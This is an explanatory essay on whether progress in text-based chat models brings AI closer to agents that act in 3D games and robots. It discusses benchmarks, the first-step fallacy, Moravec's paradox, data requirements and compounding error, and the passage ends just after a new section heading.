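# Are chatbots a step toward agents that act in three-dimensional worlds?

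## What the question asks

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini hold written conversations using language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. These models now write essays, solve mathematical problems and produce working software. An agent in a three-dimensional game, or a robot in a kitchen, must instead see where it is, decide what to do and move, in surroundings that change as it acts. Researchers disagree about whether progress on written tasks brings such agents closer. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people use the phrase "a step toward" for several different claims.

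### Chat models and agents

A language model receives a sequence of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. In training, developers feed the model vast amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The trained model can continue any document plausibly, but it is not yet a helpful assistant. To turn it into a chat model, developers train it further on conversations and human preferences, as Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) describe in *Embodied AI Agents*. Most current chat models are also vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text.

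The bulk of this training uses data that sits still. Nothing the model writes changes the next document in the pile. (Developers now add some trial and error, for instance on programming problems where software can check the answer.)

An agent works in a loop, observing its environment, choosing an action and observing the result before choosing again. Its choices determine what it sees next, so an early error can spoil later steps. Suppose an agent in a game has to fetch water. It receives a picture of a street and turns left. If the well was on the right, every later picture comes from the wrong street. A conversation partly works this way too, since the user's reply depends on the model's answer, but the user waits for that answer, and a bad one usually leaves the world unchanged.

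An embodied agent acts through a body in a three-dimensional space. The body may be a robot or a character in a game. A program that books flights through a website is an agent but is not embodied. Fung and colleagues also do not count agents that exist only on the web as embodied.

A chat model on its own cannot press a key. Engineers have to connect it to the environment with software, called a harness, that supplies its observations, its memory and the actions it may choose from. What a result means depends heavily on how much the harness does. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents running on a Google model into a new Minecraft world with one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, without ever seeing the game's picture or pressing a key. They wrote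 2,783 short JavaScript programs, which a software library named Mineflayer carried out, and they read back text giving their position, health and inventory. Walking to a set of coordinates took one instruction, because a pathfinding plugin worked out the route. The agents came up with the strategy themselves. The run is therefore good evidence about long planning through code, but almost no evidence about seeing or steering.

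Steering through a 3D world usually takes a different kind of training from a chatbot's. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that plays 3D games from the screen. The team started with a Gemini model and trained it on recordings of people playing, including the keys they pressed at each frame. Action training means training on recorded actions like these or on rewards for acting. Transfer means better performance in one domain because of learning in another, as when an agent performs better because of what its language model had earlier learned from text. Researchers test for generalisation by keeping some games or places, called held-out environments, out of training.

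### What a three-dimensional world adds

In a text game, the agent reads a description of the room, but in a three-dimensional world it sees only what is in front of its camera, so it has to turn around to find the door and then remember where the door was. The text command "go north" either works or fails, whereas an agent with a body can turn by any angle and walk any distance, and an error of a few degrees can make it hit the door frame.

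Mistakes can do more harm when an agent acts in a world than when it chats. The Minecraft agents died 605 times. One died carrying twelve portions of blaze powder that the team had spent hours trying to bring home. Another drowned with all twelve of the items needed to open the final portal, and a teammate reached the items two and a half minutes before the game would have deleted them. The game was on its Easy setting, and its dead players come back, whereas a robot that breaks a glass can't undo the mistake. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who talks with the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, thinks that the consequences of errors explain many of the gaps between what agents do well and what they do badly. He finds research assistants that write a report more useful than web agents that shop.

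Long tasks also strain memory. Over 27 hours the four agents processed about 1.35 billion tokens of input, and the software had to condense each agent's working text whenever it grew too long. The agents used notes to keep the information they would need later. One agent found a fault in the crafting command 19 minutes into the run and warned the others, and 655 of the team's later programs include the fix.

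An agent must also act quickly, because the world changes while it thinks. At 30 frames a second, a model that thinks for 10 seconds misses 300 frames. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 14 metres in that time, so the model's chosen action is based on an outdated view of the street. Current agents often take more than 10 seconds over a single action, according to *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026). *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the average gap between actions in games at 2.9 to 11.1 seconds for agents and 0.87 seconds for human volunteers. Older models were slower. In *Orak* (2025), a set of video-game tests, three of them averaged between 19.6 and 99.2 seconds per step in StarCraft, and all three scored zero at the hard level when the game ran in real time.

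Aggarwal and Welleck tested how much of the failure is due to slowness. They made 100 small on-screen games that can run live, slowed down or paused while the model computes. In one, the player must type a code on a keyboard whose keys keep drifting, so a click lands where a key used to be. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved 9% of the games live, 57% when the clock ran 64 times slower and 75% when the clock stopped between observation and action. Since the games and controls stayed the same, speed is the main obstacle for this model. There are other obstacles, because it failed a quarter of the games even with the clock stopped. Only 31% of the games require 3D vision, so the results measure timing more than spatial ability.

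A fast answer is not enough either. Tang and colleagues also tested Jev 1.13, a model that responds in under a second. It completed 8% of their tasks in all three attempts, compared with 36% for the much slower Astra. *AutoPILOT* (2026) observes that most game agents pause the game while the model generates its response, so it is worth checking whether older results were obtained this way.

### From text games to robots

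It helps to put the usual test environments in order of their distance from chat.

| Environment | What the agent does | What this step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text game | Reads a description, types a command | Each command changes the later descriptions |
| Computer desktop | Looks at screenshots, clicks and types | Vision, and hitting the right spot on a screen; some slips, such as a sent email, are final |
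| Turn-based 2D puzzle | Looks at a grid, makes one move at a time | Rules to discover by trying, with few words to help |
| Real-time 3D game | Sees through a moving camera, holds keys and moves a mouse | Partial views, continuous movement, a running clock, hours of memory |
| Robot | Reads cameras and other sensors, drives motors | Weight, friction and contact; damage that no restart undoes |

For the bottom row, Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of picking up a coffee mug. He says in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that this involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup, and he considers it much more complex than predicting the next word.

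The table's order is rough. Desktop tests normally wait for the agent, but web tasks can also run in real time, and Tang and colleagues included live auctions and ticket sales. On those web tasks, Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and the human volunteers 7.3%. In games, the people reached 72.0% and the best agent 31.7%. Tang and colleagues suggest that agents take in detailed instructions quickly and bring knowledge of the domain, while people react faster to movement. So a deadline alone does not put a task beyond a chat model. How often the scene changes before the deadline also matters. The harness can also move a task up the table. For example, Minecraft is a real-time 3D game, but the Gemini agents played it through a harness that made it close to a text game.

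### What "a step toward" can mean

One thing people mean is that future agents, such as robots or game players, will contain a descendant of today's chat models, which might interpret requests, make plans or produce the movements itself. This claim is more likely to be true if the most capable embodied agents contain a language model and get worse when engineers replace it with a network never trained on text, and less likely if agents without a language model perform as well. The presence of a language model in a robot is weak evidence on its own, since the model may only turn the owner's sentence into a command that another system carries out.

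A stronger claim is that skill transfers, meaning that what a model learned from text makes it better at acting. The clean test compares two agents in held-out environments. Both have the same body, harness and action training, but one is built on a strong language model and the other on a weak one or none. A lasting advantage for the first agent counts in favour of transfer. It counts against transfer if the advantage disappears or the second agent catches up after a little more action training. Outsiders can seldom run this test because, as Cotra points out in her conversation with Narayanan, measuring transfer requires knowing what a model was trained on, and companies do not publish that. They were discussing a related case, transfer from games, code and simulations to messy tasks such as booking flights, and agreed that whether it happens is one of the observations that would distinguish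 their views of AI progress.

The language model may instead be a tool. People can use it to write control software, build simulators and label recordings, and the finished agent need not contain it. In one small example, coding agents running on GPT-6 Astra wrote all 100 of Aggarwal and Welleck's games, and other copies checked the work, yet Astra solved only nine when it played them live. Evidently a model can build a training environment without being able to perform well in it. A comparison would support the tool claim if teams with such help produced working agents sooner or more cheaply than teams without it. The claim fails in practice if programming gets faster but robots arrive no sooner, because collecting data or repairing hardware takes up the time. A model can also be both a tool and a component of the agent. When the researchers let Astra write and run code during play, it produced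 scripts that located the drifting keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, and its live score rose from 9% to 31%.

The opposing claim is that success with text is little evidence of an ability to act. TheWrap's *Do Chatbots Get Us Any Closer to Human-Level Artificial Intelligence?* quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, calling the understanding in chatbots, which at the time were trained only on text, "not a particularly big step towards human-level intelligence". This claim contradicts the transfer claim, but it is compatible with the tool claim and with a robot whose language model merely passes on requests. Its supporters should expect scores on written tests to keep rising while scores in 3D environments stay flat. The 3D scores should stay flat even with the clock paused, because slowness alone could explain poor results in real time. If newer chat models act better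 than older ones through the same harness, with no added action training, that would be strong evidence against the claim. It is hard to check from outside whether a model has had such training, for the reason Cotra gives.

The timing results are consistent with both views. A believer in transfer can point to the 75% that Astra reaches with the clock stopped and treat the rest as an engineering problem. A sceptic can answer that acting in time is a large part of acting. If a chat model became fast enough without action training and then kept its paused score in a live game, that would help settle the question.

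### Who holds which view

Some laboratories, including Google DeepMind with SIMA 2, build agents on top of language models and add action training. Other researchers want to start from world models, learned models that predict how an environment will change, usually given an action. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun, who regards language models as a dead end, left Meta to build world models at his company AMI. Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs is also working on them. A third group, including Narayanan in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will come easily to AI.

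Language-model builders and world-model builders are no longer clearly separate groups. Google's Genie 4 is a world model that generates interactive scenes. Infobae's *Google presentó Genie 4, una IA que crea mundos con sonido* (2026) reports that a Gemini model monitors the scene, divides the user's goals into steps and checks each frame against them. In a robotics experiment, another Gemini model broke a task into steps and Genie 4 simulated them.

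## The first-step fallacy and Moravec's paradox

Two arguments about what counts as a step are older than chatbots and still come up whenever a new text program makes people think of robots. The first-step fallacy is the mistake of assuming that an early success is a step toward the final goal. Moravec's paradox is the claim that machines that reason are easier to build than machines that see and move, although people find seeing and moving easy. Neither argument depends on tests of a particular model, so people can apply both to a new system without knowing much about it.

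### A tree and the moon

When a machine does something remarkable in a narrow area, people often conclude that the whole field has moved closer to general intelligence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects examples. Admirers hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its Watson system a first step into a new era of computing, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was called a "step toward general intelligence". The usually unstated assumption is that the narrow task and general intelligence lie on a single scale, so any gain on the task is also progress toward general intelligence. If there is no such scale, the success is still real, but the conclusion does not follow. Mitchell credits the term "first-step fallacy" to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and takes her definition from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus.

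Dreyfus had made the same point decades earlier in a paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Two computer scientists, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. The man is closer to the moon, but he will not get there by climbing taller trees. He thought AI in 1965 was in the same position. He contrasted tree climbing with acceleration toward the speed of light, where each gain takes more energy than the last but progress is continuous.

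His main example was machine translation, a field Bar-Hillel had worked in. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) reports that in 1952 the equivalent of about three full-time researchers worked on the subject worldwide, spending some ten thousand dollars a year. By 1958 there were between 200 and 250, spending about three million. The early programs looked up words in a mechanical dictionary and produced rough English that an expert reader could often use. Many researchers came to believe that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel called this an illusion, because the many problems they had solved quickly were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

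One of the hard problems in machine translation was choosing the right word from context. A dictionary can list both meanings of "bank", but it can't determine whether a sentence is about a river or money, and a bigger dictionary only adds more candidates. In a report released in November 1966, a US advisory committee recommended ending government support for machine translation (Titus, 1967). Josselson (1971) describes general agreement by then that fully automatic, high-quality translation was "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible".

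Bar-Hillel was right that the dictionary programs would not achieve fully automatic, high-quality translation, but wrong to claim that it was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". He gave his reasons in an appendix titled *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. Six decades later, Mitchell lists translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that turned out to be relatively easy for machines. The systems that do it are neural networks, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text, and Bar-Hillel had specifically warned his colleagues against relying on statistics.

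SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote around 1970, is a closer parallel to chat models in virtual worlds. The program understood, in some sense, English-like commands that a person typed, and it carried them out by moving simulated blocks. According to Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, it looked as if researchers only had to extend such miniature worlds, combine them and make them more realistic. But when they tried to write programs that could follow children's stories, the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old, and nobody knew how to supply it. This problem appeared only when researchers tried tasks beyond the blocks, which is a reason to take tests in unfamiliar environments more seriously than polished demonstrations in familiar ones.

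### The reply to Dreyfus

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, answered Dreyfus in a long and angry memo. The most serious charge in Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, is that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could solve the problem. Dreyfus had also ignored the size of computers. Even if a task was beyond the machines of the day, Papert asked, what about a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity? He thought that "can computers play chess, yes or no?" was a bad question, since some computers played chess to some degree and the interesting matter was how far that could go. (A chess program beat Dreyfus himself while his paper was in press, and Papert made sure that his readers knew.)

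Papert also disputed that AI had stalled. He compared it to aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole airplanes, while the engineers who later worked on supersonic airliners each solved a specialised part of the problem. An outsider who counts finished machines will think such a field is slowing down when it is maturing.

Dreyfus made testable predictions. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and predicted that digital computers would do well in the first two, rote association and simple formal tasks such as checkers. They would make only limited progress in the third, complex formal tasks such as chess and go, and none in the fourth, the informal area, which included translating natural language and recognising varied or distorted patterns. He added that "the boundary is near". Computers have since beaten the best human players at chess and go, and they now translate natural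 language and recognise objects in photographs.

A defender can say that Dreyfus's real target was programs made of explicit facts and rules, which is largely how he describes it in his 1992 edition. There he welcomes neural networks as a more plausible approach and concedes that the failure of rule-based programs does not prove that their approach is impossible. This defence supports part of the 1965 paper, but not its claim that progress in the hard areas would need an entirely different sort of computer, because neural networks run on digital computers. It also doesn't support his view of chess, since Deep Blue won in 1997 largely by the kind of fast search that he had thought inadequate.

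The history of the perceptron, a simple neural network from the 1950s, suggests that even a careful observer could not have told good first steps from bad ones at the time. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see and write. Mitchell cites this as an early case of overconfidence, and for a long time it looked like one. In 1969 Papert and his colleague Marvin Minsky published a book showing how few kinds of problem perceptrons could solve, and neural networks fell out of favour. Yet Mitchell also describes the perceptron as a rudimentary precursor of today's deep networks, which do talk, see and write. A critic in 1970 would therefore have been wrong to deny that the perceptron was a step toward such machines, despite having good technical grounds for doing so.

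The first-step fallacy is an error in reasoning, so a conclusion reached through it may still be true. Anyone who claims that progress on chat models leads toward 3D agents, or that it will stop short of them, needs evidence for that claim.

### Moravec's explanation from evolution

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard or perhaps impossible to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old child. For example, engineers worked out how to make a computer choose a grandmaster's chess move, but robots still had trouble picking up a bishop without knocking over the pieces next to it.

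Moravec's explanation is that sensing and moving are much older abilities than abstract thought. Animals have been sensing and moving for something like a billion years, and natural selection has built the results into large parts of the human brain. These parts work without our noticing, so seeing a cup and reaching for it feels effortless. Abstract thought, which Moravec called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. We are still bad at it, so it feels hard. How hard a task feels therefore reflects how well evolution has equipped us for it, and tells us little about how much computation it takes. An engineer starting from nothing has to reproduce the results of a billion years of evolution to build a robot that walks across a room, but very little of them to build one that plays checkers.

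Moravec thought the barrier could be overcome. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he forecast that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade should make it possible to build machines that sense and move as well as reptiles do.

Moravec's view that reasoning is comparatively easy to build into machines is in tension with his claim that conscious reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. If that claim is right, a machine without such knowledge should reason badly. Either a language model's success at reasoning counts against the claim, or the model has picked up a substitute for that knowledge from text.

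### Erdil's revision

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that Moravec was partly right but that age alone cannot explain the pattern. Basic communication between animals is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore expects a human skill to be hard to match only if it meets two conditions. The skill must be old enough for natural selection to have had time to improve it, and being better at it must have greatly helped survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being better at it brought little advantage while other members of the species were bad at it. Research mathematics is too new to meet the first condition.

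He also revises the account of what evolution supplied. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each held one byte, the brain would store about 100 terabytes. The human genome holds only a few hundred megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. So our genes cannot hold a billion years of experience as finished knowledge. They can carry only a general design, which consists of the brain's layout, the way it learns and some basic instincts. Each person learns the rest in one lifetime.

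Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 arithmetic operations per second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so by the age of 30 a person has had 10^23 to 10^25 operations of "training". Leading AI systems are already trained with at least as many operations, and on far more data than a person ever sees. Erdil concludes that if people still do some things better, the brain must have better learning methods for those things, and that the two conditions indicate where such methods are likely to be.

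For forecasting he needs a sign of evolutionary pressure that someone can observe today, and he proposes the spread of ability among people. Selection tends to leave little variation in a trait that it has worked on heavily. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as the average, but some mathematicians may well be ten times as productive as others for genetic reasons. So the larger the gap between a typical person and the best, after equal training, the sooner he expects machines to take over the task, provided that they have enough data. He expects AI to automate the following kinds of work relatively early:

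- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- novels, music and digital art
- large parts of senior management that people can do remotely

Erdil puts car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons in the late group because their work needs dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also usually work in person, but Erdil leaves them out of that group because their jobs don't require complex perception or movement.

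Erdil calls all this speculative, and the measure based on spread of ability is probably its weakest part. In the comments under a copy of his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players do things that hardly anyone could learn. Another reader replied that evolution selected for walking and running, not gymnastics, and that the gap there is modest. An ordinary person can walk a marathon in about nine hours, some four and a half times the record, but the same proportion of extra time would not help that person beat a chess champion. This is a fair defence, but it shows that the measure depends heavily on how the task is described. "Moving one's body" has a small spread if it means walking and a huge one if it means the parallel bars, and the spread for plumbing could likewise be small or large.

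### Narayanan's missing cells

Arvind Narayanan rejects the whole approach. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* he observes that researchers repeat the paradox as a fact although nobody has ever tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. The trouble is where to get the sample, because the tasks that AI researchers talk about are the ones that interest them. He sorts tasks into four cells:

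| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Telling how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs; predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts; building a Dyson sphere (a hypothetical structure around a star to capture its energy) |

People who say that Moravec's paradox holds are thinking of problems like soccer and web search. Soccer interests researchers because people can play it, which proves that it can be done and makes it a good test of progress. Web search interests them because it is so useful. Programmers solve thousands of problems like measuring brightness without anyone remarking on it, and serious researchers mostly avoid problems like predicting the stock market because there has been so little progress on them.

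A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a list has 100 tasks, 25 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. How hard a task is for people then doesn't help predict how hard it is for AI, so the correlation is zero. If the list leaves out the tasks that are easy for both and those that are hard for both, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa. The correlation is then −1, although AI's abilities haven't changed. If the list keeps five tasks from each of those two groups, the correlation is still about −0.67.

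*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly argues that how hard a task is for people is weakly, rather than inversely, related to how hard it is for computers.

The criticism is strong against the popular saying that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It is weaker against Moravec's own sentence, in which he compared a few named skills and made no claim about tasks in general. It also mostly doesn't apply to Erdil, who says at the start that the two kinds of difficulty correlate weakly at best and who argues from a mechanism. Narayanan has not counted tasks either, and the size of each cell depends on how finely one divides the tasks. He has therefore shown that the opposition could come entirely from selection, but not that it does.

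A fairer test would take tasks that people could do and machines could not at some date, and record the order in which machines learned them. The results for the famous cases are mixed. Machines mastered chess before they could recognise objects in photographs, as Moravec would expect. But they recognised objects well by the mid-2010s, before AlphaGo beat a top go player in 2016 and years before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation. Sight is vastly older than go or language, so by evolutionary age it should have come last. Erdil could answer that labelled photographs were plentiful, and his theory does allow for the effect of data. But then the amount of data explains the order, and evolutionary age adds little to the explanation.

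Views about which tasks are hard have shifted too. In 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Mitchell explained the paradox by giving carrying on a conversation and walking down a crowded sidewalk as examples of what is hardest for machines.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story, because reasoning may be so entangled with older abilities that it isn't a separate skill that engineers could copy. Moravec admired programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which planned how to stack blocks, but programs of that type failed outside small domains with complete rules. Narayanan thinks the difference between closed domains like chess and open ones like law matters more than the difference between thinking and moving.

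### False comfort about robots

Narayanan thinks people are fooling themselves when they reason that robotics is hard by nature, so nobody needs to worry yet about robots taking jobs or causing accidents. His example is computer vision, which used to be a standard illustration of Moravec's paradox. Around 2012 and 2013 deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, sharply improved object recognition, and people stopped citing vision as an example. Researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but they were not yet using graphics processors, the chips that made such training fast enough. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* points out that forecasts assuming current methods will continue have failed in other areas too.

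The example shows that a "hard" problem can be solved within a couple of years and that the necessary ideas may already be in print. But it is a single case, and about 25 years passed between the book and the breakthrough. Recognising a cup in a photograph is also a different task from picking it up. Narayanan says only that a breakthrough in robotics could come tomorrow and that the paradox gives no grounds for ruling it out.

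### What follows for chat models and 3D agents

The first-step fallacy puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that skill transfers from text to action. The comparison in held-out environments, with the same body and the same action training, would supply the evidence needed. The fallacy can't be used to forecast progress. It also has little bearing on the claim that language models are useful tools for building robots, since a tool can help make something without being an early version of it.

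Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox supports a weak forecast that fluent text will come before skilled movement. Events so far agree with it. GPT-6 Astra can write a hundred small games and then fail at most of them when it has to play them live. But Erdil was writing at the end of 2024, when chatbots were already fluent and household robots were not yet skilled, so he knew this part of the order before he derived it. Only the later parts are real predictions, such as that software engineers will be automated before plumbers. His reasoning also suggests that agents in 3D games should become competent before robots in kitchens, because a virtual body can easily practise millions of times and so supply the data his theory requires. Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains supports the same forecast, because a game has fixed rules and a kitchen does not. He bases that distinction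 on decades of experience, and nobody seems to have tested it systematically either.

Even if Moravec's order is right, the gap could last two years or thirty, and better language models may or may not shorten it. If capable robots arrive in 2035, the order will have held whether they run on a descendant of today's chat models or on a network never trained on text.

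## Can text teach a model about the physical world?

Yann LeCun expects capable robots to run on networks that learn mainly from video. He argues that text contains too little data about the world, and that a model that generates one token at a time accumulates errors. Other researchers have looked inside trained networks to find out how much those networks have learned about the world.

### Bytes and a child's eyes

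LeCun's best-known argument compares a chatbot with a small child. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he says that all the text on the internet comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. He says a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through the eyes alone.

An earlier version put the child well ahead. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, copied out the arithmetic. The largest language models trained on about 10^13 tokens, which come to roughly 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and each eye sends signals to the brain along a million nerve fibres. At 10 bytes per second per fibre, the total is

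16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes.

LeCun concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the biggest models.

The child no longer comes out ahead in the second version because the round figure for text grew tenfold and the one for the child's data shrank about tenfold. The child's new total implies one byte per second per optic nerve fibre. Some estimates put the flow from the eyes to the brain even lower, at 1 to 10 megabits per second. At that rate, a child would receive between 7 × 10^12 and 7 × 10^13 bytes by the age of four, which is less than the text on the internet. So the comparison doesn't show that children get more data, but LeCun can still say that they get a comparable amount in only four years, while developers are running out of good text.

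Bytes also measure storage rather than information. The sentence "A dropped glass breaks" takes up 22 bytes and gives a model a fact that a child might learn only after an accident or two. Hours of video of a quiet kitchen take up billions of bytes, most of which repeat the previous frame. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but regards this as an advantage, because in self-supervised learning a network learns by predicting hidden parts of its data from the rest, which works only if the parts are related. That is a fair answer, but it no longer relies on the byte count as the measure. It also leaves open which kind of data teaches more about a given thing. For example, the sentence about the glass doesn't teach a model how hard to grip a wet one.

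If we count words instead, the model gets far more data than a child. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens, thousands of times as much. LeCun can say that children need so few words because they have already learned by seeing what the words refer to. But people who are born blind also learn to talk and reason. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* asks for such comparisons to include blind and deafblind people, and the images that chat models train on. The example of blind people counts against the importance of visual data in particular, but they still touch things and move around, so it doesn't show that someone could learn about the world from text alone.

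Video alone hasn't been enough either. In *V-JEPA 2*, a project LeCun worked on at Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of video, some 60 times the waking life of a four-year-old. Yet a robot arm using the network picked up a box in only a quarter of its attempts. A child sees more sharply than the network does, and also decides where to look and feels what its hands are doing, neither of which internet video records.

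### The gap in robot data

A robot has to learn from video combined with the motor commands that produced the movement. A film of someone folding a towel shows the towel and the hands, but it contains no commands. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, published in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot data that people had recorded by remote control came to about one year, and they had taken just under a year to collect it. At that rate, it would take about 100,000 years to collect as much data for a robot as ChatGPT had.

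Goldberg considers several ways of closing the gap:

- **Simulation** works well for robots that fly or walk. It works badly for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make the difference between carrying a glass of water and dropping it.
- **Internet video** is plentiful, and YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it. But nobody can yet recover finger movements from flat images precisely enough.
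- **Working robots** can record data while they do a paid job. Ambi Robotics, a company that Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages.

Goldberg wants to get working robots into service sooner by combining learned models with older engineering methods. He has a commercial interest in this approach, but he also cites Waymo's robot taxis, in which he has no stake. He is responding to Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who, according to The Robot Report, believe that the approach behind chatbots will produce humanoid butlers and surgeons within a few years. Goldberg agrees that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he thinks it will take longer.

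The figure of 100,000 years depends on the rate of collection staying the same, and Ambi's record already shows that it doesn't have to. If the amount collected doubled every year, starting from one year's worth, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth after 17 years. But Ambi's data all comes from similar jobs, so 22 years of it are less useful to a household robot than 22 years of varied data would be.

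The estimate also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot and gets no help from what the chatbot has learned. If a vision-language model can already identify a towel and list the steps for folding it, the robot data is needed only to learn the movements. How much data this saves depends on how well the model's learning transfers to robots, which can't be measured by counting data.

### Errors that compound

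LeCun's argument about errors applies to any model that produces its output one step at a time. Suppose each step has a probability e of going wrong, errors are independent, and every error is permanent. The chance of completing n steps without an error is then (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, a model completes 100 steps about 37% of the time and almost never completes 1,000.

The assumption that every error is permanent does not hold for an agent that can correct itself. If the agent immediately catches and repairs a share r of its errors, its chance of success rises to (1 − e(1 − r))^n. Repairing half of its errors raises its chance of success over 100 steps to 61%.

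| With an error rate of 1% per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error is permanent | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| The agent repairs half its errors at once | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| The agent repairs nine in ten at once | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| No error is permanent, and an agent that is off course has a 10% chance of recovering at each step | 94% | 91% | 91% |

Success still falls toward zero in the second and third rows, but more slowly, and it levels off in the last row. If e is the chance of an error at each step and c is the chance of recovering from one, the share of time the agent spends on course settles at c/(c + e), here 0.10/0.11 or about 91%, however long the task is.

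Real tasks involve both kinds of error. The Minecraft agents could come back after dying, but a robot can't restore a broken glass. If one error in ten is permanent and the rest do no lasting harm, the third row applies, and the robot gets through 1,000 steps 37% of the time. So LeCun's formula describes a real risk for robots on long tasks if e counts only permanent errors. It poorly predicts how often a chat model will fail when the model can test its code and try again.

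Models other than language models have this problem too. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained a small network to predict where a planet would be next. They gave it 50 true positions and had it generate 50 more, feeding each prediction back in as input. Tiny initial errors grew so fast that the predicted planet often ended up in the sun or flew off to infinity. They remedied this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to continue sensibly from slightly wrong inputs.

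Liu and colleagues point out that compounding error affects continuous quantities more than tokens. A model that chooses from a fixed list of tokens rounds small errors away, whereas a coordinate can drift without limit. Compounding error should therefore be a bigger problem for a model that predicts movement than for one that writes sentences. Assran and colleagues name it as a limitation of their own video-based system, which handles it by taking a single action, observing the result and planning again.

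### Boards and maps inside networks

Both of LeCun's arguments are about how models learn and write. Researchers can also examine a trained network for anything like a picture of the world, usually with a probe. They feed text into the network, record its internal activity and train the probe, a small, simple program, to read some fact from that activity, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied. If the probe also gets the fact right on new text, the network must have stored the information in some form.

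The best-known case is a network that learned the board game Othello from nothing but lists of moves. According to *From Tokens to States* (2026), a probe can read the position of the pieces from the network's activity with more than 99% accuracy. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) recounts that when researchers changed this internal board, the network chose different moves, which is evidence that it uses the board as well as storing it. Later studies found something similar in networks trained on chess games. In Llama-2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that places and dates lie along straight lines in the network's activity, so a probe can draw a rough map of the world from it.

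These findings show that predicting the next token can produce some knowledge of the things the tokens describe, but they don't show how good that knowledge is. A map of cities is also very different from the knowledge that would help a robot pour a drink, because cities don't move and books often mention their locations.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

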